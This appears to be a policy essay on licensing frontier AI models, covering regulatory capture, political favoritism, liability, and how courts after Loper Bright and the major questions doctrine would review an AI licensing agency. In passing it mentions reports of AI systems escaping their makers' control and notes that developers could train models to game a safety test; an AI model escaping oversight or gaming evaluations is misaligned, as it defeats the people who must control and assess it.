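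Licensing does require more than early warning in one respect. An early warning system is useful if it finds some dangers, but a licensing official also has to decide what to do about a model when the tests find nothing. Third Way's Sexton accepts that calling a model safe is "an assessment, not a scientific fact", and wants testing to continue after release.

### Whether licenses would protect the incumbents

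Regulatory capture happens when an industry turns regulation to its own benefit at the public's expense. In the classic account, *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries as a rule acquire regulation and shape it to serve themselves. Established companies want the state to keep out new rivals. Each company stands to gain a lot, so they lobby hard, while each customer loses too little to fight back. One of Stigler's examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not let any new airline start trunk routes since the board's creation in 1938.

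Lyons applies the argument to AI by looking at compliance costs. Suppose an application requires $20 million of testing and legal work. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.1% of it on an application, while a start-up with $50 million would spend 40%. Lyons adds that companies forced to meet a common standard have fewer ways to compete. He does not doubt that OpenAI head Sam Altman's worries about safety are sincere, but says economists were less surprised than most when Altman asked for licensing in 2023. He recalls Harold Demsetz's remark that utilities have often sought regulation because of "the inconvenience of competition". David Sacks, while serving as the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering", and the Washington Examiner repeated the charge in May 2026.

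A compute threshold addresses much of the objection about start-ups. Training a model with 10^26 operations costs at least tens of millions of dollars, so a company that needs a license already has rich backers. This reply is weaker if the agency later lowers the threshold.

Some of the best evidence on how permission requirements affect entry comes from hospitals. In many US states, anyone who wants to open or expand certain medical facilities must first get a certificate of need by showing that the area needs the new service. *Entry Regulation and Rural Health Care* (2016), by Thomas Stratmann and Christopher Koopman, compared states with and without these laws, adjusting for differences in their populations. States with the laws had about 30% fewer hospitals per person, and states that applied them to outpatient surgery centers had about 14% fewer of those centers. Unmeasured differences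 between the states could explain part of these gaps.

The end of Pennsylvania's certificate-of-need law in 1996 gives a cleaner test. David Cutler, Robert Huckman and Jonathan Kolstad studied it in *Input Constraints and the Efficiency of Entry* (2010). Over the following years, the number of hospitals offering heart bypass surgery rose by more than 40%, and operations shifted toward better surgeons. But the economists estimated that the change left society about as well off as before, because the new programs were expensive to set up.

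Both studies support Stigler's claim that permission requirements keep competitors out. Their numbers do not apply to AI, because certificates of need are meant to limit supply, and existing hospitals can often object to a rival's application. An AI agency that considered only danger would have no reason to ask whether the country needed another model. Congress could help keep the agency's review limited to danger by giving competitors no role in an application.

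Fewer competitors would not by itself prove that the industry had captured the agency. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss complain that scholars often infer capture just because a rule benefits an industry. They want critics to say what the public interest required, show that policy moved away from it and toward the industry, and show that the industry intended and caused the move. Altman's testimony meets only a small part of this test. He asked for a license requirement, but whether it would harm the public is disputed. In earlier work, Carpenter also showed how a regulator free of industry influence might still approve familiar companies faster because it knows more about them. That would still put start-ups at a disadvantage, but the remedy would be better testing of newcomers rather than an inquiry into lobbying.

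Carpenter and Moss also describe capture that weakens regulation, where companies persuade officials to ask less of them. A licensing agency captured this way might approve whatever the largest developers submit. Capture could also happen under voluntary testing. ABC News reports that critics of the testing center's new ties to the White House fear the center will alter or mute its findings to please the technology industry.

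### Rewards and punishments

The favoritism argument concerns the politicians who control the agency. Loesel (2026) makes it in *Washington Doesn’t Need Beijing’s AI Playbook*, an essay for the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida. Loesel argues that because a developer earns nothing from a new model until it can sell it, an administration able to hold up the sale can ask for something in return. Loesel suggests it might first ask for proof that the model will not help to build cyberweapons, and later ask why the model disagrees with federal policy.

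Loesel's evidence is from China, which began requiring internet platforms to register their algorithms in 2022 and extended registration and security assessments to public AI services the next year. Regulators then began withholding approval until they were satisfied with a model's politics, which turned the register into a licensing regime. China's case shows how easily a government can attach new conditions to an approval. It is weaker evidence of how far an American agency could go, because China's regulators do not face independent courts or a First Amendment.

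A Cato essay published the same month warned of censorship and retaliation against companies with dissenting views and pointed to Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, according to the summary in ThinkTankWeekly's *AI Pre-Approval Proposal Could Hand Washington a Kill Switch* (2026). Castro likewise thinks developers would compete less on technical merit and more on their standing with regulators.

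Two hypothetical companies, Alder and Birch, have new models that are equally safe. Testers let each model try 100 times to break into a realistic copy of a hospital's network, and each succeeds three times. Alder's chief executive campaigned for the President, while Birch is suing the Pentagon. Every month of delay costs either company $200 million in sales.

Suppose first that the statute requires the agency to license any model that poses "no unreasonable risk". The agency licenses Alder after one month. It asks Birch for more tests, then for a plan to monitor customers, then for time to consult the intelligence agencies, and grants the license after six months. A careful regulator might make any of these requests. Birch has lost $1 billion more than Alder, so it would have been better off giving up anything worth less than that, including its lawsuit, to avoid the extra wait. Nobody at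 the agency needs to put such a bargain in writing. Birch could ask a court to find the difference in treatment arbitrary, but it would need to see Alder's file, and the case might easily outlast the delay.

Now suppose the statute requires the agency to license any model that succeeds fewer than five times in the 100 attempts, and to decide within two months. Both companies pass. The agency can still favor Alder by acting on its application early, but Birch waits at most one month longer and loses $200 million instead of $1 billion. If the agency refuses a license, a judge only has to check that three successes is under the limit of five.

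Even with a precise standard, officials could favor Alder when they choose the test, and a developer could train its model to do well on it. More seriously, Birch's model might turn out to be good at designing toxins, which a test of hacking would miss. The agency would need an exception for unforeseen dangers, and that exception would bring back much of the discretion that the precise standard removed. The knowledge argument is therefore a reason for Congress to write a flexible standard, while the favoritism argument is a reason to write a precise one. The less anyone can predict about AI, the more flexible the standard has to be, and the easier it becomes to treat Birch unfairly. Some proposals make this problem worse than necessary, for instance by scoring applicants partly on reputation.

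Officials can also play favorites without a licensing statute, so blocking a licensing bill does not by itself prevent favoritism. After the government used export controls against two Anthropic models in June, *The White House’s Approach to Frontier AI* (Londoño, 2026) called the result a "licensing system in disguise". Londoño still opposes FDA-style approval, but concedes that a process set up by Congress would at least provide public reasons and a chance to appeal. *What’s Worse Than an “FDA for AI”?*, from the newsletter of Neil Chilson, another critic of licensing, also calls for clear statutory standards. Both pieces favor a lighter law than supporters of licensing do.

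### The case for mandatory vetting

Sexton's memo for Third Way draws the opposite conclusion from the same events. He argues that the government can already stop a release through improvised decisions, which look political even when they are not. He also thinks voluntary testing is fragile because a developer can quit at any time. He wants the law to require an independent judgment on every frontier model before release and to bar failing models from the market.

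Several of his conditions address the critics' objections. Decisions to block a model should expire after a set time and be reversible where possible, which would limit the harm from a mistaken refusal. The government should publish as much of each evaluation as it can. Defenders of critical infrastructure should get a new model before the general public, so they can find and fix weaknesses. The rules should be light enough not to deter responsible competitors.

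Sexton considers giving the decision to the federal testing center or to private independent verification organizations. He admits that the center might be slow, and that this or a later administration could use the center's power for reasons unrelated to safety. Private auditors might be better protected from the White House, but the developers would pay them, so they could become "rubber stamps for industry".

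His best argument is that voluntary testing protects the public least from the developer most likely to refuse it. His analogies are less convincing. He says the United States vets cars, medicines and nuclear technology before they reach the public, but American carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, and regulators check afterward. That system is closer to what many critics of licensing would accept. Nuclear power is a better precedent for him, though people who blame licensing for how few reactors the country has built will see it as a reason not to license AI.

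### Lawsuits and self-policing instead

Lyons would rely on developers' own incentives, backed by the courts. He notes that nobody forced Anthropic to hold back Mythos. The company found the danger in its own tests and gave access to a small group of firms that could use the model to improve their defenses. If a developer is less careful and someone gets hurt, Lyons expects lawsuits to make the developer pay and judgments to show over time which designs and uses cause real injuries. This approach makes good use of scattered knowledge, since neither a court nor a regulator has to predict every harm.

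The economist Steven Shavell argued in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) that lawsuits have the advantage over regulation when companies understand their own risks better than regulators do. Regulation has the advantage when a company could not pay for the harm it might cause or would probably escape being sued. Frontier AI seems to meet all three conditions.

Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of enabling an attack that does $500 billion of damage, and that $50 million of extra safeguards would halve the chance. The safeguards would reduce society's expected loss by $250 million (0.0005 × $500 billion), five times their cost. But a developer worth $10 billion can lose at most $10 billion, so the safeguards would reduce its own expected loss by only $5 million. Under these assumptions, a developer that cared only about profit would buy the safeguards only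 if it were worth at least $100 billion.

The largest developers are worth more than that, so the threat of a lawsuit may influence them more than it influences a reckless start-up. But they also have a reasonable chance of avoiding liability, because a hacker would have carried out the attack and the victims would have to prove that the model made a difference. If the victims had a 1 in 5 chance of winning, even a developer able to pay the full $500 billion would only break even on the safeguards. Just Security, a law and policy journal, accuses the industry of making recovery even harder by telling legislators that existing law is sufficient and then telling judges that it was never meant to cover AI.

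Congress could strengthen liability by requiring developers to carry insurance. Insurers would have a reason to test models and charge more for dangerous ones, but they too could pay only so much. Since 1957, Congress has required insurance for nuclear power and capped liability, while keeping licensing.

Self-policing depends on every capable developer being careful, and Mythos is an example of one developer being careful. In September 2026, after alarming reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control, President Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact. Two months later, ABC News found that the administration had not said how it would monitor them. According to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026), the government may also let industry leaders set up their own organization to write safety and security standards.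 Such an organization would know far more about the models than the current federal testing staff. It would also let the largest developers write standards for their future competitors, which is what Stigler's followers fear from a licensing agency.

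## How courts read an agency's statute after Loper Bright

If Congress created a licensing agency despite these objections, developers who lost before it would ask judges to overrule it. Critics who expect the developers to succeed usually start with *Loper Bright*. That decision reduced agencies' power only over what statutes mean, and the Supreme Court has since told lower courts to defer more to agencies' technical judgments.

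### Chevron's two steps

In 1981, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) made it easier for factories to change their equipment. The Clean Air Act required a permit for a new or modified "stationary source" of pollution, and the agency decided that a whole plant could count as one source. A company could then install a dirtier boiler without a permit if it cut emissions elsewhere on the site. An environmental group sued, and in 1984 the Supreme Court sided with the agency in *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council*.

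The Court told judges to review an agency's reading of its statute in two steps. A judge first used the ordinary tools of interpretation to ask whether Congress had directly addressed the precise question. If it had, the judge enforced Congress's answer. If the statute was silent or ambiguous, the judge went on to the second step and accepted any permissible reading by the agency, even if the judge would have chosen a different one. The Court later justified this deference by presuming that Congress wants an agency to resolve ambiguities in the statute it administers.

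Chevron deference could help either political side. In the original case it let the Reagan administration loosen a rule, and another administration could have used it to tighten the rule again. To get deference, an agency usually had to adopt its reading through notice-and-comment rulemaking or a formal adjudication. Courts did not defer on questions of vast economic and political significance, which now fall under the major questions doctrine. By 2024 the Supreme Court had not deferred to an agency under Chevron for eight years, though lower courts still did.

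### What the Court decided in Loper Bright

*Loper Bright* began with a dispute about who pays for the observers that some fishing boats must carry. The National Marine Fisheries Service said the boats' owners had to pay, and two appeals courts upheld its rule, applying *Chevron*. The Supreme Court agreed to consider only whether to keep *Chevron*, so it sent the cases back without deciding whether the rule was lawful.

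In the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), Chief Justice John Roberts wrote for six justices that *Chevron* conflicted with the Administrative Procedure Act. Section 706 of the act requires courts to "decide all relevant questions of law". It sets deferential tests for an agency's factual findings and policy choices but none for its legal interpretations, and Roberts concluded that Congress had meant judges to answer legal questions themselves. In his view, every statute has a single best meaning, fixed when Congress enacts it, and judges must find it.

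Roberts also rejected Chevron's presumption that Congress wants the agency to resolve ambiguities in a statute. He reasoned that Congress may have overlooked the question or failed to agree on an answer, and that judges routinely resolve ambiguities in cases that involve no agency.

Sometimes, though, the best reading of a statute is that Congress gave the agency discretion. Roberts mentioned statutes that expressly tell an agency to define a term, that let it fill in the details of a scheme, or that use flexible words such as "appropriate" or "reasonable". The judge then determines the limits of the agency's authority and checks that the agency reasoned properly within them.

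An agency can still try to persuade the judge on everything else. Under *Skidmore v. Swift* (1944), a court gives more weight to an agency's reading the more thorough, well reasoned and consistent it is. Roberts added that a reading is especially useful if the agency adopted it soon after Congress passed the law and has kept to it since, or if it rests on facts the agency knows well. Lawyers call this Skidmore weight, and it never obliges a judge to agree.

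Past decisions that upheld agency actions under Chevron remain good law, and a court cannot overrule them just because they relied on Chevron. This rule would do little for a new AI agency, which would have no past decisions to rely on unless Congress borrowed wording that courts had already interpreted in older statutes.

The new approach also makes the law harder to change. Under Chevron, an agency could change its reading of an ambiguous statute, and could sometimes depart from a court's earlier reading. Now, once a court has settled what the words mean, its reading binds the agency until a court overrules it or Congress amends the statute. A developer planning a two-year training run would welcome that stability. But if a court decided in 2028 which computations count as "training", its answer could still bind the agency in 2033, when developers might be building models by a method nobody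 had thought of in 2028. A lenient administration would be as constrained as a strict one, since it could no longer narrow the statute by reinterpreting it.

### Kagan's dissent

Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the Court's three liberals, argued that Congress would usually want the agency to resolve ambiguities. She began with three examples. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates proteins as biological products, and someone has to decide when a chain of amino acids counts as a protein. Medicare adjusts hospital payments for wages in each "geographic area", which could mean a city, a county or a metropolitan region. Congress also ordered "substantial restoration of the natural quiet" at the Grand Canyon without saying how many flights that allowed.

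Kagan thought, as she had at oral argument, that agencies were better placed than courts to answer such questions, which call for scientific knowledge, experience running a program, or a choice between competing goals. Roberts had written that courts, not agencies, have special competence in resolving statutory ambiguities. Kagan called that claim "malarkey" when applied to questions like hers. She named AI as one of the fields in which judges would now play "a commanding role".

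The majority's answer on expertise is partly convincing. Judges hear from both sides and from outside experts, and they have the agency's own explanation, so the agency can still inform the court without deference. Chevron also covered many questions that needed no scientific training. Expertise in fisheries, for example, is little help in deciding whether Congress meant boat owners to pay an observer's wages.

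Kagan's argument is stronger when a well-informed reader would still find two readings equally good. The judge then has to choose between them, which in the Grand Canyon example means deciding how much noise to accept for the sake of tourism. Roberts denied that this happens, because he believed the tools of interpretation always lead to a best answer. Kagan replied that in her examples Congress had not fixed a best answer "in any real-world sense". She also cited research finding that Chevron made judges' politics less influential in their decisions. Roberts gave this little weight, since judges who reach a step that favors the agency will tend to agree that the agency wins.

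One of Kagan's complaints was that the majority changed how courts read hundreds of statutes after Congress had passed them. Congress wrote those statutes over forty years while Chevron was the rule, and she knew of only two in which it had opted out. This complaint would not apply to AI licensing, because anyone drafting an AI statute now knows that judges will resolve its ambiguities and can write it accordingly.

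### One licensing statute, three disputes

Suppose Congress passes a fuller version of the licensing statute imagined earlier. Nobody may release a "frontier model", defined as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, without a license. A license holder must apply again after any "substantial modification, as the agency shall define by rule". The agency must refuse a license if it finds the model dangerous, meaning that the model would materially help someone attack critical infrastructure.

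Rowan, a small software company, downloads a licensed model that took 3 × 10^26 operations to train. Rowan then fine-tunes a copy, or trains it a little further, to handle medical billing. This takes 10^22 operations, about one thirty-thousandth of the original training. When Rowan releases the copy, the agency says it is a new frontier model that needs its own license, because producing it took more than 10^26 operations. Rowan answers that its own training was far below that threshold and that the copy is still the model the agency has already licensed.

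This dispute is about what "frontier model" means. Under Chevron, if the agency had adopted its view in a rule, a judge would probably have found the definition ambiguous on this point and upheld the agency's reading. A later agency head who preferred Rowan's reading could have adopted it and won too. Today the judge has to decide which reading is best.

Rowan can point to the provision on substantial modifications, which Congress would have had little need for if every altered copy were a new model. The agency can reply that this provision covers only license holders. On Rowan's reading, anyone else could download a licensed model, train away its safeguards with very little computation, and release the result. A judge could reasonably go either way. The agency would improve its chances if it had taken this position in its first rule, kept to it, and published experiments showing how little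 training it takes to remove safeguards. The experiments would give its reading weight under Skidmore, but the judge could accept their results and still rule for Rowan.

Maple, the original developer, has a different dispute with the agency, over what counts as a substantial modification. The agency's definition covers any further training that uses more than 1% of the original computation. Maple's further training used 2%, but Maple argues that a modification is substantial only if it changes what the model can do.

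Maple's definition might well be better, but the judge is not supposed to choose between them, because Congress told the agency to write one. *Loper Bright* gives an example of this kind of delegation, a labor law that exempts certain companions for the elderly and has the Labor Secretary define the exemption's terms by regulation. The judge asks only whether the agency's definition fits within the word "substantial" and whether the agency had good reasons for choosing 1%. A rule that covered every bug fix would fail, since "substantial" must exclude something. The result would have been much the same under *Chevron*, because courts already gave such definitions controlling weight unless they were arbitrary or clearly contrary to the statute. At most, a judge may now be stricter about what "substantial" can cover.

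Later, Maple applies for a license for a new model. The agency's testers let it attack a simulated power station 40 times, and it takes control 12 times. Maple's own testers saw it succeed once in 40 attempts. Maple complains that the agency gave the model network diagrams that a real attacker would not have. The agency finds the model dangerous and refuses the license.

Chevron never applied to findings of fact, so its end doesn't affect this dispute. If the agency had held a formal hearing, the court would ask whether substantial evidence supported the finding. Otherwise, it would use arbitrary-and-capricious review. The agency would probably win if it explained that criminals often steal such diagrams, even if the judge trusted Maple's tests more, but it would probably lose if it had ignored those tests.

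| Question | What the judge asks now | What Chevron would have changed |
|---|---|---|
| Is Rowan's fine-tuned copy a new frontier model? | Which reading of the statute is best, giving the agency's view Skidmore weight? | A great deal: the agency would have won with any reasonable reading |
| Has Maple made a substantial modification? | Is the agency's definition within the power Congress gave it, and did the agency justify it? | Very little |
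| Is Maple's new model dangerous? | Does the evidence support the finding, and did the agency answer Maple's objections? | Nothing |

Maple's lawyers would therefore like to turn their factual dispute into a legal one. They might argue that a model "materially helps" an attacker only if the attacker could not get the same help elsewhere, and that equally capable models can be downloaded for free. If the judge agrees that the dispute is about what the phrase means, the agency's 12 successes no longer settle the case.

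The justices disagreed about where to draw this line. In a 1944 case, the Court had deferred to the National Labor Relations Board's decision that newsboys were "employees". Roberts said such deference was limited to decisions closely tied to the facts, and that the Court had applied it inconsistently. Kagan replied that deciding whether "employee" covers newsboys is itself a decision about what the word means. The majority did not give judges a clear test for questions that mix law and fact, so an AI agency should expect many lawsuits about them.

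### Seven County and technical judgments

The Court said more about deference on facts and policy in May 2025, in a case about an 88-mile railroad in Utah. Before approving the line, the Surface Transportation Board wrote an environmental report of more than 3,600 pages. An appeals court threw out the approval because the report included too little about the extra oil drilling and refining that the railroad might lead to. The Supreme Court reversed that decision 8–0, according to SCOTUSblog's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado*.

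In an opinion excerpted in Rieders Travis' *Administrative Law-NEPA-Deference to Administration*, Justice Brett Kavanaugh told courts to give agencies "substantial deference" on the scope and contents of environmental reports. He also explained how this deference fits with *Loper Bright*, as Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Seven County v. Eagle County* recounts. Judges review an agency's reading of a statute from scratch (*de novo*), but when the agency uses discretion that a statute gives it, they ask only whether its decision was reasonable and reasonably explained.

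This would help an AI agency a good deal in its dispute with Maple over the power-station tests. How many attempts to run and whether to supply network diagrams are technical choices, much like how far to trace a railroad's effects. *Supreme Court Unanimous Ruling in Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, published by the conservative Federalist Society, describes *Loper Bright* and *Seven County* as complementary, with courts deciding what statutes mean and agencies leading on science and policy.

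Other lawyers are less sure how far *Seven County* reaches. It concerned the National Environmental Policy Act, under which an agency has to write a report but does not have to act on it. Columbia Law School's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition* (2025) leaves open whether the Court clarified, modified or invented the standards for reviewing such reports. Glicksman (2025), in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, is skeptical and contrasts the Court's sudden enthusiasm for deference with its growing antagonism toward agencies. The railroad board had also approved a project, and a court might defer less to an agency that stops one.

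A case from a month earlier suggests that courts can treat refusals similarly. Companies need the FDA's authorization to sell new tobacco products, and makers of flavored e-cigarettes complained that the agency had changed the evidence it required from them. In *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments*, the Court unanimously rejected the claim that this change made the refusals arbitrary, though it left one other issue for the lower court. *Summer 2026 Update* (Hickman, Pierce and Walker, 2026) includes the case among the most significant recent ones for students of administrative law. It is a closer precedent for AI licensing than the railroad case because the companies needed the agency's approval before they could sell their products.

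Some opponents of Chevron also support this kind of deference. Bolinder (2026), who worked on the fishing companies' briefs in *Loper Bright*, argues that arbitrary-and-capricious review should be "extremely deferential". The same legal theory that libertarians welcomed when it was used against Chevron could therefore protect an AI agency's test results.

### How long a rule stays open to challenge

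Three days after *Loper Bright*, the Court gave newer companies more time to challenge old rules. In *Corner Post v. Board of Governors*, a North Dakota truck stop that opened in 2018 wanted to contest a 2011 Federal Reserve rule on debit-card fees. Companies generally have six years to sue the federal government. The lower courts counted from the rule's publication, so the truck stop's time had run out before it opened. The Supreme Court held, 6 to 3, that the six years begin when the rule first injures the company suing.

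If the AI agency published its definition of a substantial modification in 2028, a six-year limit running from publication would bar direct challenges after 2034. Under *Corner Post*, a start-up first affected by the rule in 2036 could sue until 2042. New AI companies appear every year, so the agency could never be sure that challenges had ended. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson warned in dissent of a "tsunami of lawsuits" from *Corner Post* and *Loper Bright* together.

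The danger is probably smaller for AI. The largest developers would sue over an important rule as soon as the agency issued it, and a later challenger would have to deal with the resulting court decisions, though it could still sue in an appeals court in another part of the country. Congress can also set a shorter deadline for lawsuits, as it did in the Clean Air Act, which generally allows 60 days.

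A court can sometimes reject an agency's reading of a statute even after a short deadline for challenging it has passed. *McLaughlin Chiropractic v. McKesson*, decided in June 2025, was a private lawsuit over unwanted faxes. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had interpreted the relevant statute years earlier, and the 60 days for challenging its order had long passed. The Court held that the trial judge could still interpret the statute independently. If the AI agency took a company to court for releasing an unlicensed model, the company could probably ask the judge to do the same, unless Congress had expressly ruled this out.

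### What courts have done since

*The Impact of Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (Craig 2025) examines how courts used the decision in its first six months, up to December 27, 2024. The sample includes every decision citing *Loper Bright* from the Supreme Court (10), the federal appeals courts (111) and state courts (28), plus 121 federal trial court decisions that discussed the case seriously. It leaves out about 150 trial court decisions that only mentioned the case.

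Agencies usually lost when they defended new rules. Lower federal courts fully upheld a new rule in 6 decisions and blocked one or sent it back in 31, a failure rate of almost 84%. Agencies did much better when they defended orders, of which courts upheld 54 (71%) and found 22 at least partly invalid. Across all civil cases, the government won about 63%.

The difference between rules and orders matters for AI because the APA counts a licensing decision as an order. In one order that Craig lists as upheld, the FCC revoked a Chinese-owned phone company's authorization to operate in the United States. On these figures, an AI agency could expect to do fairly well in court when it refused or revoked a single license, and worse when it defended the general criteria in its rules. That gives it a reason to develop its criteria case by case, which would make them harder for developers to predict.

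The 84% figure counts court decisions, several of which concerned the same rule, and should not be read as a forecast. Opponents of a new rule can often choose a court they expect to be sympathetic, and they are most likely to sue over rules that use an old statute in a new way. Craig thinks courts would probably have struck down many of these rules under *Chevron* as well. To isolate the effect of *Loper Bright*, one would have to compare these figures with those for similar cases from the years before it.

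The individual decisions are a better guide to how judges reason. Several concerned a 2018 law that lets federal prisoners earn time off their sentences. A judge in New Jersey rejected a regulation under which prisoners could start earning credits only once they reached their assigned prison, because Congress had let them start when they entered federal custody. But a judge in Minnesota accepted the Bureau of Prisons' view of how the law applies to people serving several sentences at once, noting that Congress had expressly left some details to officials and giving weight to the bureau's experience. Rowan would cite the New Jersey decision, and the AI agency would cite the Minnesota one.

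Mulvey and Pepson (2026), in *A New Age Dawns on First Street*, review the Supreme Court's use of *Loper Bright* in its 2024–25 term. Both work for Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a free-market group, and Mulvey represented fishing companies in *Loper Bright*. They welcome the Court's confirmation that judges interpret statutes independently. They also find that the Court has revived two old guides to interpretation, under which an agency's reading carries more weight if it dates from around the time of the statute or has stayed consistent. An AI agency would therefore benefit from taking its legal positions early and keeping them.

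An agency can still win when judges interpret its statute for themselves. In *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (March 2025), the Court considered whether a kit of unassembled gun parts could be a "firearm", a question that resembles Rowan's. Seven justices upheld a federal rule that covered such kits, at least against a challenge to the rule as a whole. They relied mainly on the words of the statute and treated the agency's consistent past practice as further evidence of their meaning.

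### What Dean Ball expected for AI

The technology policy writer Dean Ball published *What Overruling Chevron Means for AI* in Hyperdimensional within a week of *Loper Bright*. He thought the decision was right but expected its effects to take years to appear and perhaps to be smaller than others forecast. He also predicted that judges would interpret laws unevenly.

The second prediction came true within six months, when Craig found lower courts disagreeing about what remained of other kinds of deference, including Skidmore. Ball's caution about timing also looks right for frontier AI, if only because Congress has not yet passed a licensing statute for courts to interpret.

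Ball worried most that agencies would avoid the courts. He credited Adam Thierer with observing that officials can use recommendations and guidance instead of formal rules. President Biden's 2023 executive order already required developers to report large training runs to the Commerce Department. Ball imagined an official there asking a company to delay a model until after an election. Only the company could sue, and Ball was not sure on what grounds. He called this "governance by email" and considered it worse than Chevron.

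Federal oversight of frontier models has since developed largely through voluntary testing and agreements with the White House, much as Ball feared. The Trump administration opposed new AI regulation on policy grounds, and agencies had no frontier-model statute on which to base binding rules, so *Loper Bright* is probably not the main reason.

Ball also pointed out that the majority had relied on the APA, which Congress can amend. Congress could therefore write Chevron deference into a new AI law and let the agency decide whether Rowan's copy needs a license. Justice Clarence Thomas had already argued in his concurring opinion that such deference is unconstitutional "[r]egardless of what a statute says", because it forces judges to give up their own judgment. Justice Neil Gorsuch also raised constitutional objections to Chevron, but the other four members of the majority did not say whether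 they agreed.

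## When an agency needs clear permission from Congress: the major questions doctrine

*Loper Bright* governs ordinary disputes about what a statute means. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency that claims power of vast economic and political significance must also show that Congress clearly authorized that power. A rule against releasing frontier models without a license would almost certainly be significant enough to trigger the doctrine. Whether the doctrine would stop an AI agency therefore depends mostly on how clearly its statute authorizes such a rule.

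### What makes a question major

The Clean Air Act requires the EPA to limit power plants' emissions based on the "best system of emission reduction". For decades the agency took this to mean equipment and practices that make each plant run more cleanly. In 2015 it decided that the best system was to generate less electricity from coal and more from gas, wind and solar. This would cut coal's share of national generation from 38% to 27% by 2030.

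In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), Chief Justice John Roberts wrote for six Supreme Court justices that the agency had no such power. He reasoned that the agency had claimed a sweeping new power under an old and rarely used provision. That power would let a pollution regulator decide how Americans get their energy, and the agency had admitted in a budget request that such work took expertise it had not traditionally needed. Compliance would cost billions of dollars, and Congress had repeatedly declined to pass a similar scheme.

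The next year, in *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023), the Court stopped President Biden from canceling student debt. A 2003 law, the HEROES Act, let the Education Secretary "waive or modify" the rules of student aid programs in a national emergency. Earlier Secretaries had used it for small matters, such as letting students take a leave of absence without a written request. Biden's Secretary tried to use it to cancel about $430 billion owed by 43 million people. The majority held that "modify" means to make modest changes. It added that a plan this expensive and unprecedented needed clear authorization from Congress, which the law did not give.

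Many routine regulations cost billions of dollars, so it matters whether cost alone can trigger the doctrine. Justice Neil Gorsuch has suggested that it can, and some lower courts have agreed. Max Sarinsky of New York University's Institute for Policy Integrity disputes this in *Tallying the Votes from Learning Resources*, published in Notice & Comment, where he counts at least five current justices who would apply the doctrine only if the claimed power is also unprecedented and would transform the agency's role. An AI license requirement would easily be important enough, but it would be unprecedented only if the agency based it on a statute that nobody had read that way before.

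### What counts as clear authorization

The agency needs more than a plausible reading of its statute. Roberts accepted in *West Virginia* that one could call a shift from coal to wind a "system", but thought the word could cover almost anything.

General wording in a statute is sometimes enough, however. In January 2022 the Court blocked a federal workplace safety agency rule requiring 84 million workers to get vaccinated against COVID-19 or take weekly tests. The agency had relied on its power to ensure "safe and healthful working conditions", but in half a century it had never issued a broad public health rule. On the same day, the Court allowed the federal health department to require vaccination of health-care workers under a similarly general power to set safety requirements for health-care facilities. That department already regularly told those facilities what precautions their staff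 must take.

The major questions doctrine is harder for an agency to satisfy than the test in *Loper Bright*. Suppose a judge concludes that an old consumer protection law probably lets an agency license AI models, although the opposite reading is also reasonable. The agency wins under *Loper Bright* because its reading is the better one, but it may still lose under the major questions doctrine because the law is not clear. Congress can then pass a clearer law.

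Under the nondelegation doctrine, courts ask separately whether the Constitution lets Congress grant the power at all. They could strike down even a statute that grants the power in plain words, and Congress could not fix the problem by granting the same power more clearly.

### The 2026 tariff case

The Supreme Court's most recent major questions case concerned a President's power. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 lets the President "regulate" imports, among other things, after declaring an emergency over a foreign threat. President Trump used it in 2025 to impose tariffs on goods from every trading partner, at one point reaching 145% on most Chinese goods. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, decided on February 20, 2026, the Court held 6 to 3 that the act does not authorize tariffs. The justices split into three groups of three over the reasons.

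Roberts, with Gorsuch and Justice Amy Coney Barrett, relied on the doctrine. No President had used the act to impose a tariff in almost fifty years. When Congress does delegate power over tariffs, it uses words such as "duty" and sets limits, for example a maximum of 15% for 150 days. Roberts thought Congress would be especially unlikely to use vague language to hand over its power to tax.

Justice Elena Kagan, joined by Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson, thought the government lost under the ordinary rules for reading statutes, so she did not need the doctrine. The act lists nine verbs and eleven kinds of transaction, which combine into 99 actions a President may take. She pointed out that none of the 98 besides the one in dispute raises revenue. Gorsuch said she had all but applied the doctrine herself, but Kagan replied that she had not come to accept it.

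Justice Brett Kavanaugh, with Justices Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito, would have upheld the tariffs. He thought the authorization was clear, partly because President Nixon's lawyers had successfully defended a 10% tariff under an earlier law with the same wording. He also argued that the doctrine should not apply to foreign affairs, where Congress often deliberately gives the President broad discretion. Roberts answered that the government had conceded Presidents have no power of their own to impose tariffs in peacetime. Gorsuch would relax the doctrine only where the President has powers of his own, for instance as commander in chief.

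### Gorsuch and Barrett on the basis for the doctrine

Gorsuch and Barrett agreed about the tariffs but disagreed about why the doctrine exists. Barrett had explained her view in the student loan case with an example. A parent hands a babysitter a credit card and says to make sure the kids have fun, and the babysitter takes them to an amusement park for two days and a night in a hotel. The trip is fun, but Barrett thinks any sensible listener would know that the parent did not mean this. She thinks a reasonable reader of a statute likewise expects Congress to make the biggest decisions itself, so she sees the doctrine as part of finding the statute's most natural meaning.

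Gorsuch replies that common sense about the word "fun" cannot explain why the babysitter is at fault, because rollercoasters are fun. Nobody would object if the other parent had taken the children on the same trip. He thinks the babysitter is at fault because people who act on someone else's authority need express permission for anything extraordinary. He applies the same rule to officials to protect the power the Constitution gives to Congress. He would apply it even if an ordinary reading of the statute favored the officials.

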